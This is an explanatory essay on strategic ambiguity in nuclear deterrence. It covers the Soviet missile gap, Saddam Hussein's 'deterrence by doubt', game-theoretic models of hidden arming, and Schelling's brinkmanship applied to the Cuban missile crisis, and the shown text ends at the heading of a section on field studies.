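The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a few weeks later, so Khrushchev's boasts were based on a real rocket. On February 5, 1959, he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported that he also claimed pinpoint accuracy "to any part of the globe". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history by two CIA analysts, reports that the agency accepted the claim of mass production as fact that June.

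The United States had little to check Soviet missile claims against. The Soviet police state kept foreigners out of most of the country and punished citizens who talked to them. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, list this secrecy among the causes of the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief that the Soviets were pulling far ahead in missiles. They also cite deceptive Soviet announcements, thin intelligence, biased analysis and the success of the Soviet tests.

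The slow pace of Soviet testing suggested a smaller force. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts advising the CIA had expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been only 15. The panel called the Soviet programme's pace "deliberate" but still thought that 400 to 500 missiles might be operational by late 1962. Its members didn't know that Moscow had decided to deploy very few of its first ICBM, the SS-6, a cumbersome rocket weighing about 500,000 pounds. Soviet engineers kept testing the SS-6, which American analysts naturally took as a sign that many more were coming.

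Parkinson and Potter compare the intelligence agencies' February 1960 estimate with the number of launchers that later analysis showed the Soviets had deployed.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. American newspapers were just as pessimistic. According to NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), they reported that Moscow had hundreds of operational launchers, and John Kennedy made the gap a major issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

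Khrushchev was using imaginary missiles as a substitute for other forces. An American briefing published by the State Department describes a speech in which he declared that nuclear and missile strength would assure Soviet safety, and confirms that Soviet bomber production had slowed. But the boasts won him little abroad. In the winter of 1958–59 he gave the Western allies six months to accept a German peace treaty on his terms. They jointly refused, and he let the deadline pass. The Soviet tests and Sputnik had led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and Khrushchev's claims of mass production gave Congress no reason to slow them.

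### What the photographs showed

In February 1960, the head of the CIA's missile branch reported that his analysts had not identified a single Soviet ICBM launch site. This proved little because they had seen so little of the country. The Air Force could still believe the Soviets had hundreds of missiles, and senators attacked the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, for playing down the danger.

The U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, changed this. Analysts learned what an ICBM launch site looked like from photographs of the Soviet test range. Sites in the field closely resembled those at the range, so analysts could search pictures of the rest of the country for the same layout. They could also rule out suspected sites, which they could not have done from Khrushchev's statements. Spies and intercepted communications helped too.

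Shortly before the new evidence arrived, American agencies still disagreed about whether the Soviets had "a few" launchers or as many as 125, according to a 1961 document from the Office of the Historian. Their September 1961 estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the force at 10 to 25 launchers able to reach the United States, down from 50 to 100 in June. Analysts had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places they had never suspected, and many of the sites they had previously suspected turned out to be empty. According to the estimate, Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength".

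Air Force intelligence dissented. It put the force at about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and predicted about 250 for mid-1963. The other agencies predicted 75 to 125, and the actual figure was 91.

The new September estimate of ten to twenty-five launchers was still too high for 1961, when the Soviet Union had four. If an American attack would have destroyed each launcher with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the four survived was about 34 per cent. With the same assumption, an American planner who believed the estimate would have put the chance at 65 per cent for ten launchers and 93 per cent for twenty-five. Secrecy therefore still gave the Soviet Union some protection after the bluff had failed, because the Americans had good coverage of only a little over half of the likeliest areas and had to allow for sites they had missed. Khrushchev got this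 smaller benefit from having a few real missiles in a very large country, and would have had it without boasting.

The Soviet Union was also much less exposed than its four ICBM launchers suggest. It had bombers and submarines that could attack the United States, and about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The State Department document calls the ICBMs a grave threat to a number of American cities but only a limited one to American nuclear forces. Moscow could therefore hope to punish an attack, but it could not threaten to disarm the United States, although Khrushchev's claims implied that it could.

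### Telling Moscow that Washington knew

Governments usually keep their intelligence findings secret, but the Kennedy administration decided to share its findings with Moscow through a speech by the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric. He delivered *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1961) to a group of businessmen at Hot Springs, Virginia, on October 21, during a crisis over Western access to Berlin.

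He gave no count of Soviet missiles in the excerpts that Time printed. He listed American forces, including 600 heavy bombers, and then claimed that the American forces that survived a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as destructive as everything the Soviets could launch in it. Nobody could responsibly make this comparison without knowing roughly how big the Soviet force was. A Soviet official who knew the true figure could work out that the Americans knew it too.

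The administration also briefed its NATO allies in detail, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of their governments. A letter to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, held by the National Library of Medicine, sums up the message as "Look, we know what you have" and adds that the speech would have driven a Soviet intelligence officer up the wall. According to the Weapons and Warfare website, a weak source, the defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, responded by bringing forward his own speech to the Communist Party congress in Moscow to October 23 and told the delegates that the threat did not frighten them.

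Gilpatric gave two reasons for the speech in an interview, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986). The administration wanted to convince Moscow that it would meet any threat to Berlin, and it wanted the allies to build up their conventional forces. Kennedy read the speech beforehand, his adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote parts of it, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes. In another interview, held by WGBH, Gilpatric recalled that after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba that April, the administration did not want Khrushchev to think it felt weak.

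The speech mattered because it made clear to Khrushchev that Washington knew he was bluffing, so he could no longer expect Kennedy to give way in a confrontation over Berlin. Had the Americans kept this knowledge private, he would have kept bluffing and might have risked one.

He also had reason to worry about what Washington might do with its knowledge. In July 1961 military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on plans for a pre-emptive nuclear strike, according to The American Prospect (1994). Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently thought that the American lead in missiles might be big enough for a successful first strike in late 1963. They expected that lead partly because alarm over Soviet missiles had sped up American programmes. The discovery that the gap favoured the United States did little to slow the build-up. Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force first asked for several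 thousand of the new Minuteman missiles, and that he and McNamara settled on a thousand. No president acted on the plans, but a country that feared a first strike had strong reason for alarm, because the exaggeration had helped to justify a larger American force and the truth then revealed how few Soviet missiles that force would have to destroy.

### Why Saddam kept the doubt alive

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, under inspection. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for the weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It did so without inspectors watching, and for years it could not convince them that nothing was left.

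There is good evidence that Saddam saw some use in leaving doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured Iraqi records and interviews with his officials, wrote in 2006 that he told his inner circle Iraq had none but "flatly rejected a suggestion that the regime remove all doubts to the contrary". *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) quotes this passage and explains that he thought the truth would embolden his enemies to attack. The Iraqi general Hamdani called the policy *deterrence by doubt*, meaning that an attacker is deterred because it cannot rule out that the target is armed.

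Saddam mostly wanted to deter enemies close to home. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) reports that both he and his deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, confirmed that he wanted to deter Iran and a Shiite uprising. David Kay, who led the weapons search before Duelfer, called this "creative ambiguity" and thought Saddam wanted the benefits of having weapons without the drawbacks. Saddam kept the secret even from his top commanders, who learned only months before the war that there were no weapons to use.

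Scholars still disagree about how deliberate the ambiguity was. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that much of it was unintended. Iraqi leaders feared that admitting past cheating would bring more punishment, and they had trouble getting their subordinates to cooperate with inspectors. This explanation fits some of the evidence better than a deliberate plan does. For example, in 2002 American analysts learned that Iraqi officers had discussed removing the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. The analysts took this for concealment, but according to Woods and his colleagues the officers were trying to comply with the UN's demands.

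The strongest evidence for a deliberate policy also calls for caution, because much of it comes from defeated officials, who may have preferred to sound cunning rather than trapped when talking to their captors. Most likely, fear, disorder and a long habit of deceit created most of the doubt about Iraq's weapons, and Saddam then chose not to clear it up because he thought it protected him from Iran. He let inspectors return in November 2002, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to keep Washington uncertain whatever the risk.

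By then, a partial effort by Iraq was too late. The inspectors found no stockpiles, but the Bush administration treated the remaining gaps in Iraq's account as proof of hidden weapons, and the invasion began in March 2003. The administration had other motives and might have attacked even if Iraq had fully accounted for its weapons, but it would have found it much harder to make the public case for war.

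### A model of hidden arming

The economists Baliga and Sjöström built a mathematical model in which a bluff like Saddam's can keep enemies in doubt, even though they understand the reason for bluffing. This is puzzling because, if doubt protects a state that has no weapons, the state can save the money it would spend on building them. Its enemies can work this out too, so they should stop believing in the weapons, and the doubt should disappear.

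The model has two players, a big power that everyone knows is armed and a small power that starts without advanced weapons. Only the big power knows its gain a from attacking the small power, which may be negative because some governments would rather not attack anyone. The small power secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and only the small power learns whether it worked. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who cost very little and never make a mistake. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

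If the target is armed, attacking it costs the big power an extra c in the fighting. Leaving it armed also has a cost, d, because the weapons may spread or reach terrorists. An attack removes this danger. Let x be the chance that the target is armed. Attacking is worth a − xc on average, and holding back is worth −xd, so the big power attacks if

a > x(c − d)

With c at 10 and d at 2, weapons that the big power knows about deter it if a is below 8, and an even chance of weapons deters it if a is below 4. If it knows that there are no weapons, nothing deters it from attacking if it expects any gain. An unarmed state that lets its enemy believe there is an even chance it has weapons is therefore half as well protected as an armed state that shows its weapons.

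This is the earlier decision rule G + W > pL, with a as G, c as L, x as p and xd as W, so the danger of waiting also depends on x here. A higher chance that the target is armed raises the expected loss both from attacking and from holding back. Doubt deters only if c is larger than d. If d were 14 and c still 10, an even chance of weapons would lower the threshold to −2, and the big power would attack even if attacking a state it knew to be unarmed would have brought it a small loss.

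### Why an armed state may stay silent

Certainty protects an armed state better than doubt, so such a state seems to have a strong reason to show its weapons. But if all armed states did so, everyone would take silence as an admission of weakness, and the doubt would be gone. An earlier model by the economist Joel Sobel (1992) takes each country's strength as given. In it, doubt keeps strong countries from taking advantage of weak ones, so the weak gain from it and the strong dislike it.

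Baliga and Sjöström add a second secret, which is whether the small power's government is ordinary or "crazy". By "crazy" they mean a government that is rational but more likely to share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors who count the weapons cannot tell which kind of government owns them. An armed "crazy" government is so dangerous to the big power that d is greater than c.

Suppose one small power in ten is reckless, and leaving it armed harms the big power by 11, compared with 1 for an ordinary government. The average is 2, the value of d used above. Now suppose most armed states keep quiet but one invites inspectors in. A reckless government gains more than an ordinary one from being left alone with its weapons, so it has more reason to show them if that would prevent an attack. The big power therefore suspects the state is reckless. If it becomes certain, its threshold falls to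 10 − 11, or −1, and it will attack even at a small loss. An ordinary armed state can foresee this, so it stays silent.

The argument depends heavily on how the big power would interpret an unexpected move. If everyone expects armed states to admit inspectors, then admitting them is not a bad sign, and the big power can infer from a state's silence that it has no weapons. In the model, this pattern can sustain itself, but so can the one in which armed states keep quiet. The model can therefore explain why an armed state might keep quiet, but it can't predict whether a given one will.

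### Fewer weapons and more mistaken attacks

In the model, the big power stays in doubt because the small power sometimes does arm. Ordinary governments build weapons just often enough to maintain that doubt, and the big power attacks just often enough to make the weapons worth their price. Governments need not choose at random for this to happen. If only the small power knows what its programme would cost, it can arm when the cost is low and refrain when it is high, and the big power will still be unsure.

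Filling in the remaining numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 10, and a programme costs 3.5 and succeeds four times in five. An attack costs the small power 10, but only 2 if it has weapons to defend itself. Solving the model with these numbers, and ignoring the small cost of inspections, gives two quite different scenarios.

| | Weapons always revealed | Weapons never revealed |
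|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small power is armed | 80% | 29% |
| Chance of an attack on an armed state | 11% | 16% |
| Chance of an attack on an unarmed state | 13% | 39% |
| Chance of any attack | 24% | 55% |

Every small power arms if it knows that the big power will find out whether it has, because any government that would gain by attacking an unarmed state would then know that it was unarmed. With secrecy, an ordinary government starts a programme only 29 per cent of the time. In this example every kind of big power, including the most aggressive, is better off with secrecy because an attacker is less likely to face advanced weapons.

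But secrecy more than doubles the number of attacks. In about 12 per cent of cases, the big power attacks an armed state that it would have left alone had it known about the weapons. The small power also does slightly worse with secrecy, losing 5.5 on average if it is an ordinary government, compared with 5.0 when everything is in the open. Once the pattern of secrecy is established, though, a small power that opens up alone is more likely to be attacked. The chance of attack is 55 per cent if it stays silent, 67 per cent if it proves it is unarmed and 73 per cent if it reveals weapons.

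Whether secrecy reduces arming depends on the price of the programme. Below about 1.5 in this example, all small powers arm whether or not anyone can see them, so secrecy prevents no weapons and only causes mistakes. Above about 4.2, the case supporters of inspections usually have in mind, an ordinary government wouldn't arm even in the open, so the big power gains nothing by tolerating secrecy. Secrecy reduces arming only between these two prices, and every kind of big power benefits only in the part of that range above about 3.3.

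Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power speak first. Governments that would gain moderately from an attack want to know whether the target is armed, so they demand inspections, even though the demand makes the small power more likely to arm. Doves, who would never attack, and hawks, who would attack either way, both send a friendly message to keep the small power from arming. If hawks are common enough, the small power stops believing friendly messages, and this arrangement no longer holds. Because hawks never demand inspections in the model, such a demand is not always a sign that a government is looking for an excuse to attack.

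In the model, secrecy can reduce the number of weapons in the world. This is surprising because the Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on the opposite assumption. But my numbers could be changed as easily as anyone's, and nobody has measured the cost of a weapons programme against the fear of attack in a way that would show which range a real country is in.

### When inspections do better

Benson and Wen are more sceptical. They note that about 190 countries have signed the treaty and accepted inspections, which is odd if states gain so much from leaving their weapons in doubt. Their model differs in assuming that a programme always succeeds, that some governments want the weapons for their own sake, and that the big power can either attack a state or offer to pay it to disarm.

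They find that deterrence by doubt works only under narrow conditions. The big power must fear an armed target enough to attack it if it saw the weapons being built, but not enough to attack a target that may have built nothing. Suppose that half of all targets badly want weapons and have built them, and the rest have not. If the big power would lose 10 by attacking an armed state and 2 by attacking an unarmed one, it would attack a visibly armed target once its fear exceeded 10, but would attack a target that might be unarmed only once its fear exceeded 12. Doubt can therefore restrain it only when its fear is between 10 and 12. The target must also value weapons in war enough to outweigh the expense of building them and the losses from fighting, and value having them in peacetime even more.

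Outside this band, secrecy either raises the risk of war or has no effect on it. Inspections also make a deal easier, because the big power can check that the other side is complying. Benson and Wen divide the possible cases into six regions, and doubt makes war less likely in only one of them. Since real countries may all fall in a single region, this does not mean that doubt would help one country in six. They suggest that India was in the favourable region before its 1998 nuclear tests. The United States disliked the Indian programme but could tolerate it, and generally preferred that India leave its status vague.

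Iraq fits much less well, and Benson and Wen call it an impure case. Iraq had signed the treaty, and Washington was demanding inspections rather than tolerating doubt. Saddam may have thought that admitting inspectors while leaving some things unclear would be safer than refusing them. Benson and Wen find the American decision to attack harder to explain, but suggest that Saddam's obstruction may have made the inspections little better than no inspections at all.

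In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors are never wrong, so a clean report reduces x to zero. Real inspectors can miss weapons. If Washington was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of finding them, a clean report would have lowered its estimate to about 82 per cent. To lower it much further, inspectors would have needed far more access and time, and a believable record of what Iraq had destroyed in 1991.

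Saddam's deeper difficulty was that Iran and the United States saw the same evidence. The Iranian government probably thought mostly about what Iraqi chemical weapons would do to its army, so its c was high and its d low. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders worried more about leaving such weapons in Saddam's hands. Suppose x was 0.7 and c was 10 for both countries. If d was 2 for Iran, the doubt would deter it from attacking unless it stood to gain more than 5.6. If d was 14 for the United States, the same doubt would lower its threshold for attacking to −2.8. These figures are invented, but Saddam did face this problem. He could not publicly reassure Washington without also telling Tehran that he was unarmed, and he feared Iran more, although the United States turned out to be the greater threat.

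## Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, and Cuba in 1962

Saddam Hussein's enemies were unsure whether he had weapons. Even when a government's weapons are in plain view, an enemy able to destroy it in return may not believe that it would ever use them. The American economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in the late 1950s and proposed a "threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

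### Why a small risk is easier to believe

Suppose two countries can each destroy the other no matter who strikes first. If one threatens all-out war over a smaller matter, carrying out the threat would be suicide, so it has every reason to do nothing if the other side ignores the threat. Saying that it *may* retaliate is hardly better. In Schelling's view, a government that says this admits that it can still choose whether to retaliate, and the enemy can guess what it will choose.

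A threat of nuclear war is easier to believe if the outcome is partly outside the government's control. When forces go on alert or warships begin stopping merchant ships, a false alarm or a frightened officer becomes more likely to start a war that neither side wants. A government that would never choose nuclear war may still be willing to make one slightly more likely, and the enemy can see that it has done so. Schelling compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat and drown them both unless the other rows, the threat won't be believed, but rocking the boat is more persuasive because it might tip over by accident.

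Schelling thought a threat that leaves something to chance could work even if governments were no more careless than usual. They act on incomplete evidence, and they can commit themselves to positions from which neither side is willing to back down. Their decisions in a crisis may also depend on who is in the room and which studies are finished, so a government cannot predict exactly what it will do.

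A small risk is also safer for the side making the threat. If it threatens certain war and has misjudged the enemy, it must either fight or back down. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war, it can carry out the threat and still have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding it. This matters most when the purpose is to make an enemy stop something it has already begun, because the threatener must then start the punishment before the enemy complies. Nobody would choose certain catastrophe, but a government might accept a 1 per cent risk of it for each week the enemy refuses to comply.

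Schelling concluded that a limited war could be a powerful threat even for a side with little hope of winning it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he argued that the main consequence of such a war, and perhaps its purpose, was to raise the risk of a larger one, so it was a mistake to judge NATO's troops in Europe only by whether they could stop a Soviet invasion.

### Two climbers on one rope

Schelling's best-known illustration has two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But one can step closer to the edge, where the ground is loose, and the other may give in to end the danger. Schelling imagined the edge as a slope that gets steeper, so neither climber knows exactly how dangerous the next step is.

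How much risk a climber will accept depends on the stakes. Let V be what the climber gains by winning instead of giving way, and D the loss from a fall. If the other climber will give way after one more step, and the step carries a risk r of a fall, it is worth taking as long as (1 − r)V is greater than rD, or

r < V/(V + D)

If D is 100 and V is 5, the climber will accept a risk of up to 4.8 per cent. If V is 25, the limit is 20 per cent. The climber with the higher limit can therefore win by taking a step that carries a 10 per cent risk, because the other won't match it. If both knew these limits, the less determined climber would give way before anyone moved. Usually they don't know each other's limits, and they take risks partly to find out.

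At 1 per cent a week, the total risk passes 4.8 per cent in the fifth week, so the less determined climber should refuse a contest that it expects to last that long. However, a climber that has survived four weeks no longer has to count the risk already run. If it thinks the other will give way next week, it faces only a 1 per cent risk for the same prize, and it may reason the same way a week later. A contest can therefore last much longer than either side would have agreed to at the start.

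This is encouraging for a weak state, because the formula has no term for the number of weapons. A state that cares more about the outcome can accept more risk than a stronger enemy. But the enemy's weapons can still affect D. If a strong attacker could destroy most of the weak side's missiles and reduce its own loss from 100 to 20, then with V still at 5 the attacker would accept a risk of 20 per cent instead of 4.8. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig makes a similar argument for nuclear superiority. Pauly and McDermott, who study the psychology of brinkmanship, compare such a strike to cutting the rope before pushing the other climber off. They point out that the knife may not be sharp enough, and that the other climber may see it and act first.

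### Surviving weapons and uncontrolled events

In Schelling's image of two climbers roped together, the rope is the part that depends on first-strike uncertainty. An attacker that might destroy all the defender's weapons has to consider whether any would survive. Schelling was concerned with the separate danger that events would get out of control, which could remain even if the attacker knew where every missile was, as long as it could not destroy them all.

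The two kinds of uncertainty also deter different acts. Hidden missiles make a disarming strike less attractive, but they may do little to prevent a blockade or a border raid if nobody expects the defender to use them in response. A risk of escalation can deter those smaller acts too, but the defender has to share that risk, whereas hiding missiles need not make war more likely.

The chance of retaliation after a disarming strike is the chance that some weapons survive multiplied by the chance that the defender then uses them. If the first is 50 per cent and the second is 20 per cent, the attacker faces a 10 per cent chance of retaliation. Perfect hiding places would raise that only to 20 per cent. Raising the chance of use to 60 per cent, with the chance of survival still at 50 per cent, would raise it to 30 per cent.

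The two chances may not be independent, because a strike that destroys most of the weapons may also kill the leaders or cut their communications. If only the leaders can order retaliation, the 20 per cent might fall to 5, and the total to 2.5 per cent. Giving local commanders authority in advance would reduce this problem but also make an unauthorised launch more likely in peacetime.

Schelling accepted the advice to "keep the enemy guessing" as long as the enemy was not guessing about the threatener's own motives. Israel's enemies can guess that it would rather not use nuclear weapons in a limited war, so being vague about whether it would use them adds little to deterrence. A real danger of losing control would deter them more, but it would also endanger Israel.

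The United States has a similar problem over Taiwan, because China may doubt American willingness to fight. Seibt (2026), an American army strategist, argues that the danger of a local war spreading, possibly to nuclear weapons, might deter Beijing even if it expected to win locally. He admits the deterrent would fail if Chinese leaders were confident of controlling escalation or of winning quickly. China might also use this danger to keep the United States out.

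### What an air strike on Cuba could promise

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy considered bombing the sites, invading the island, or blockading it. An air strike would have been a disarming strike against one small part of the Soviet force, so the records of his decision show how a leader considering such a strike treated doubt about what would survive.

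On October 16, the first day of the discussions, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that a strike would never be 100 per cent effective. By October 20 Kennedy favoured a blockade, but he wanted to hear from the air commanders before making a final decision. They met the next morning. According to notes taken by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, Taylor said the military could at best destroy 90 per cent of the *known* missiles. The Americans had located about 30 missiles and assumed that about 48 were on the island. On those figures, a successful strike would have destroyed about 27 missiles, or 56 per cent of the assumed total, and left about 21.

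American intelligence thought that only 8 to 12 of these missiles were ready to fire. If a strike had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived would have been 57 per cent with 8 missiles and 72 per cent with 12. American intelligence had not confirmed that any nuclear warheads for the missiles had reached Cuba, but Kennedy's advisers assumed that they had, so the missiles still restrained Washington.

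It is less certain how much this influenced Kennedy. His brother Robert, the attorney general, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that the commanders' answer removed the president's last doubts about the blockade. Kennedy had worried that a blockade would leave the missiles in place, and now he heard that an air strike might leave some too. But he had already leaned towards the blockade the day before, and he had other strong reasons to choose it. Robert Kennedy compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor and feared that the Soviet response could lead to nuclear war. Taylor expected the bombing to continue for days and end in an invasion. A blockade gave Khrushchev time to withdraw and kept the air strike available.

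The doubt about surviving missiles was therefore an important reason for the blockade, but probably not the decisive one. Even if the air force could have guaranteed destroying every missile in Cuba, the Soviets might still have responded elsewhere, such as against West Berlin. The doubt did not rule out an attack either, since Kennedy told the air force to be ready to strike at any time from the next day.

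Schelling's theory explains the blockade better than it explains the rejection of the air strike. Stopping Soviet ships could not remove missiles that had already arrived, but it raised the risk of shots at sea and so pressured Khrushchev to withdraw them. Several accidents added to the danger. Pauly and McDermott describe how an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and how the American fighters sent up in response carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of standard alert procedures. Soviet forces in Cuba shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission. American radars, hastily turned south to watch Cuba, gave false warnings of missile attack.

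On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. According to the usual brinkmanship account, he was less willing than Kennedy to accept the risk of escalation. But Kennedy also made concessions, publicly promising not to invade Cuba and privately promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. Fear of losing control seems to have pushed both leaders towards a bargain, with Khrushchev making the larger and more public concession. The United States had far more long-range missiles and bombers, so Khrushchev's fear of losing control is hard to separate from his fear of losing the war.

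### Weapons that nobody suspected

The Soviet Union had also sent roughly a hundred tactical nuclear warheads to Cuba to use against an invasion. About 80 were for coastal cruise missiles, 12 were for short-range rockets, and six were bombs for aircraft. American planners did not know the warheads were there. Reconnaissance photographs in late October showed a rocket launcher that could fire nuclear or conventional warheads, but they had no evidence that nuclear ones had come with it. McNamara learned of the tactical warheads only in 1992, when a former Soviet general described them at a conference in Havana.

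These warheads could have destroyed much of an invasion force on the beaches, but they did almost nothing to discourage Washington from planning an invasion. The decision rule depends on the attacker's estimate of p, and weapons that Washington did not know about added almost nothing to that estimate. A thousand hidden warheads would have deterred an invasion no better than a hundred. Secrecy can deter only if the attacker suspects that there are hidden weapons, as Iraq's enemies did before 2003 and Israel's enemies do about its submarines.

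Moscow might have made an invasion less attractive by announcing its tactical warheads. But an early announcement would have drawn attention to the missile shipments and might have led Kennedy to attack before the defences were ready. Announcing them early would have raised W as well as p. Keeping the warheads secret made sense if the Soviets wanted to surprise an invasion force, but not if they wanted to prevent an invasion.

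Schelling's risks also have to be visible to influence the other side. Each of the four Soviet submarines near Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo, but the American sailors hunting them did not know this. On October 27 American ships dropped practice depth charges to force one submarine to the surface. According to a Soviet officer on board, its exhausted captain ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready before others calmed him. Kennedy was therefore taking a bigger risk than he realised, and Khrushchev gained no leverage from it.

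### Leaders who can still choose

Pauly and McDermott object that an accident does not start a nuclear war by itself, because somebody still has to decide how to respond. After the U-2 was shot down over Cuba, Kennedy chose not to attack the missile site responsible, although his advisers had earlier agreed on such an attack. If leaders stay in control and war would be suicidal, they will stop after each accident, so it is unclear why the risk of accidents should frighten anyone.

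They answer that leaders themselves are unpredictable. An accident can anger or panic a leader, or convince him that the other side acted deliberately. Leaders also tend to assume that an enemy government is more united than their own, so they may mistake a local commander's act for national policy. A leader who keeps the power to choose may therefore still make a disastrous choice, and the enemy knows this.

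This correction is useful, but it departs from Schelling less than it seems to. He listed panic, madness and misjudgement among the sources of chance, and he wrote about the intellectual and emotional limits of officials in a crisis. Pauly and McDermott add a detailed explanation, which he did not give, of how these turn an incident into a decision for war.

Robert Powell, a political scientist who built mathematical models of nuclear crises, had raised a similar difficulty in 1985. He distinguished a model in which escalation is uncontrolled from one in which leaders control it. If both sides' nuclear forces are safe from attack and both leaders are rational, a limited attack should stay limited, and only accident or irrationality is left to chance. In later work he treated risk as growing simply because a crisis continues. Pauly and McDermott think this leaves out too much, since leaders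 can also create risk, for example by ordering pilots to fly close to enemy aircraft.

If the risk of war grows by itself during a crisis, a weak state can apply pressure by refusing to end the crisis, without building more weapons. If leaders control escalation, that pressure disappears unless they might lose control of themselves, and here anger may help the weak state. Survivors of a disarming strike have little to gain by firing their few remaining missiles, but they may want revenge. James Baker, the American secretary of state, appealed to that motive in 1991 when he warned Iraq about chemical weapons, saying that "the American people would demand vengeance."

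Pretending to be irrational is less promising. In 1969 President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the Vietnam War, so he sent 18 nuclear-armed B-52 bombers towards Soviet airspace. A senior North Vietnamese official later said that his government had seen through this, because Nixon was withdrawing American troops and his "stick" was getting smaller. The flights were still dangerous, as two of the bombers accidentally came too close to each other. A weak state that behaves wildly but visibly lacks the means to carry out its threats may run a similar risk without gaining anything. If it does convince the enemy that it is mad, the enemy may see no point in conceding to a state that might attack anyway.

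A strong attacker may also fail to notice the risk. Pauly and McDermott cite research showing that people at the top of hierarchies overestimate their control over events. A weak state that relies on the danger of accidents therefore needs an enemy who takes that danger seriously.

### When the risk of nuclear war requires more soldiers

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) models a dispute between a defender and a challenger that both have nuclear weapons. The defender chooses how many conventional forces to build, the challenger decides whether to seize some territory, and the defender then decides whether to fight. Neither would start a nuclear war on purpose, but any conventional war between them could escalate by accident, and a longer war leaves more time for accidents.

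Let p_w be the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, which rises with its forces. The war ends conventionally at a rate of α/[p_w(1 − p_w)], so an even contest lasts longest. At the same time there is a constant rate n at which it becomes nuclear. Let v be the value that each side puts on the territory, c the cost of fighting per month and N the loss from a nuclear exchange. For simplicity, both sides have the same values here. The challenger stays out if

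p_w ≥ αv/(c + nN)

and the defender is willing to fight if

p_w ≥ 1 − αv/(c + nN)

Deterrence requires both conditions. A higher nuclear risk makes the challenger easier to discourage but also makes the defender less willing to fight. The table shows the results for α = 0.1, c = 15 and N = 1,000.

| Value of the territory to each side | Chance of winning the defender needs with no nuclear risk | With a nuclear risk of 0.5% a month | With a nuclear risk of 1% a month |
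|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 50% | 60% |
| 50 | 67% | 75% | 80% |

When both sides value the territory highly, a small nuclear risk lets the defender manage with weaker forces. Doubling the risk removes part of this benefit, because the defender then becomes the more reluctant of the two. When both sides care less, any nuclear risk means the defender needs stronger forces, or the challenger will expect it to back down. These effects are large, although even at a risk of 1 per cent a month, an evenly matched war in this example would have only about a 2.4 per cent chance of becoming nuclear.

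Schram concludes that nuclear risk is an imperfect substitute for conventional forces. A weak defender can more safely rely on nuclear risk to protect territory that it would obviously fight hard to keep. For less important territory, nuclear risk may increase the number of soldiers the defender needs, and it may not be able to afford them.

A weak defender also can't assume that a little more strength will help. In one of Schram's examples, the defender's expected result from fighting gets worse as its chance of winning rises towards about 35 per cent, because the war becomes more even, lasts longer and is more likely to turn nuclear. The result improves only with larger forces. In Powell's 2015 model, by contrast, adding conventional forces always increases the nuclear risk, which tends to make states hold back. Schram thinks states may instead use overwhelming force to end a war quickly,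 and partly explains the Soviet repression of Hungary in 1956 this way. If so, the fear of escalation that a weak side relies on for protection could lead to a faster and heavier attack.

Schram's model does not cover the Cuban crisis, where the nuclear risk arose without a conventional war. It also leaves out conflicts over a state's survival, in which a government might deliberately use nuclear weapons first. A state that expects a disarming strike faces such a conflict, so for it the model is only a warning that shared danger can weaken the defender's will as well as the attacker's.

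## Experiments and field studies on hidden protection and unknown risks

No government has tried to disarm a nuclear-armed enemy in a surprise attack, so the historical record can't be used to measure how often doubt about surviving weapons prevents such attacks. Car theft is common enough to measure, and thieves may also be unable to tell which cars are protected. Researchers have more control in laboratory experiments, where they can keep the average risk the same but describe it exactly to some participants and vaguely to others.

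### A hidden tracker in one car out of fifty

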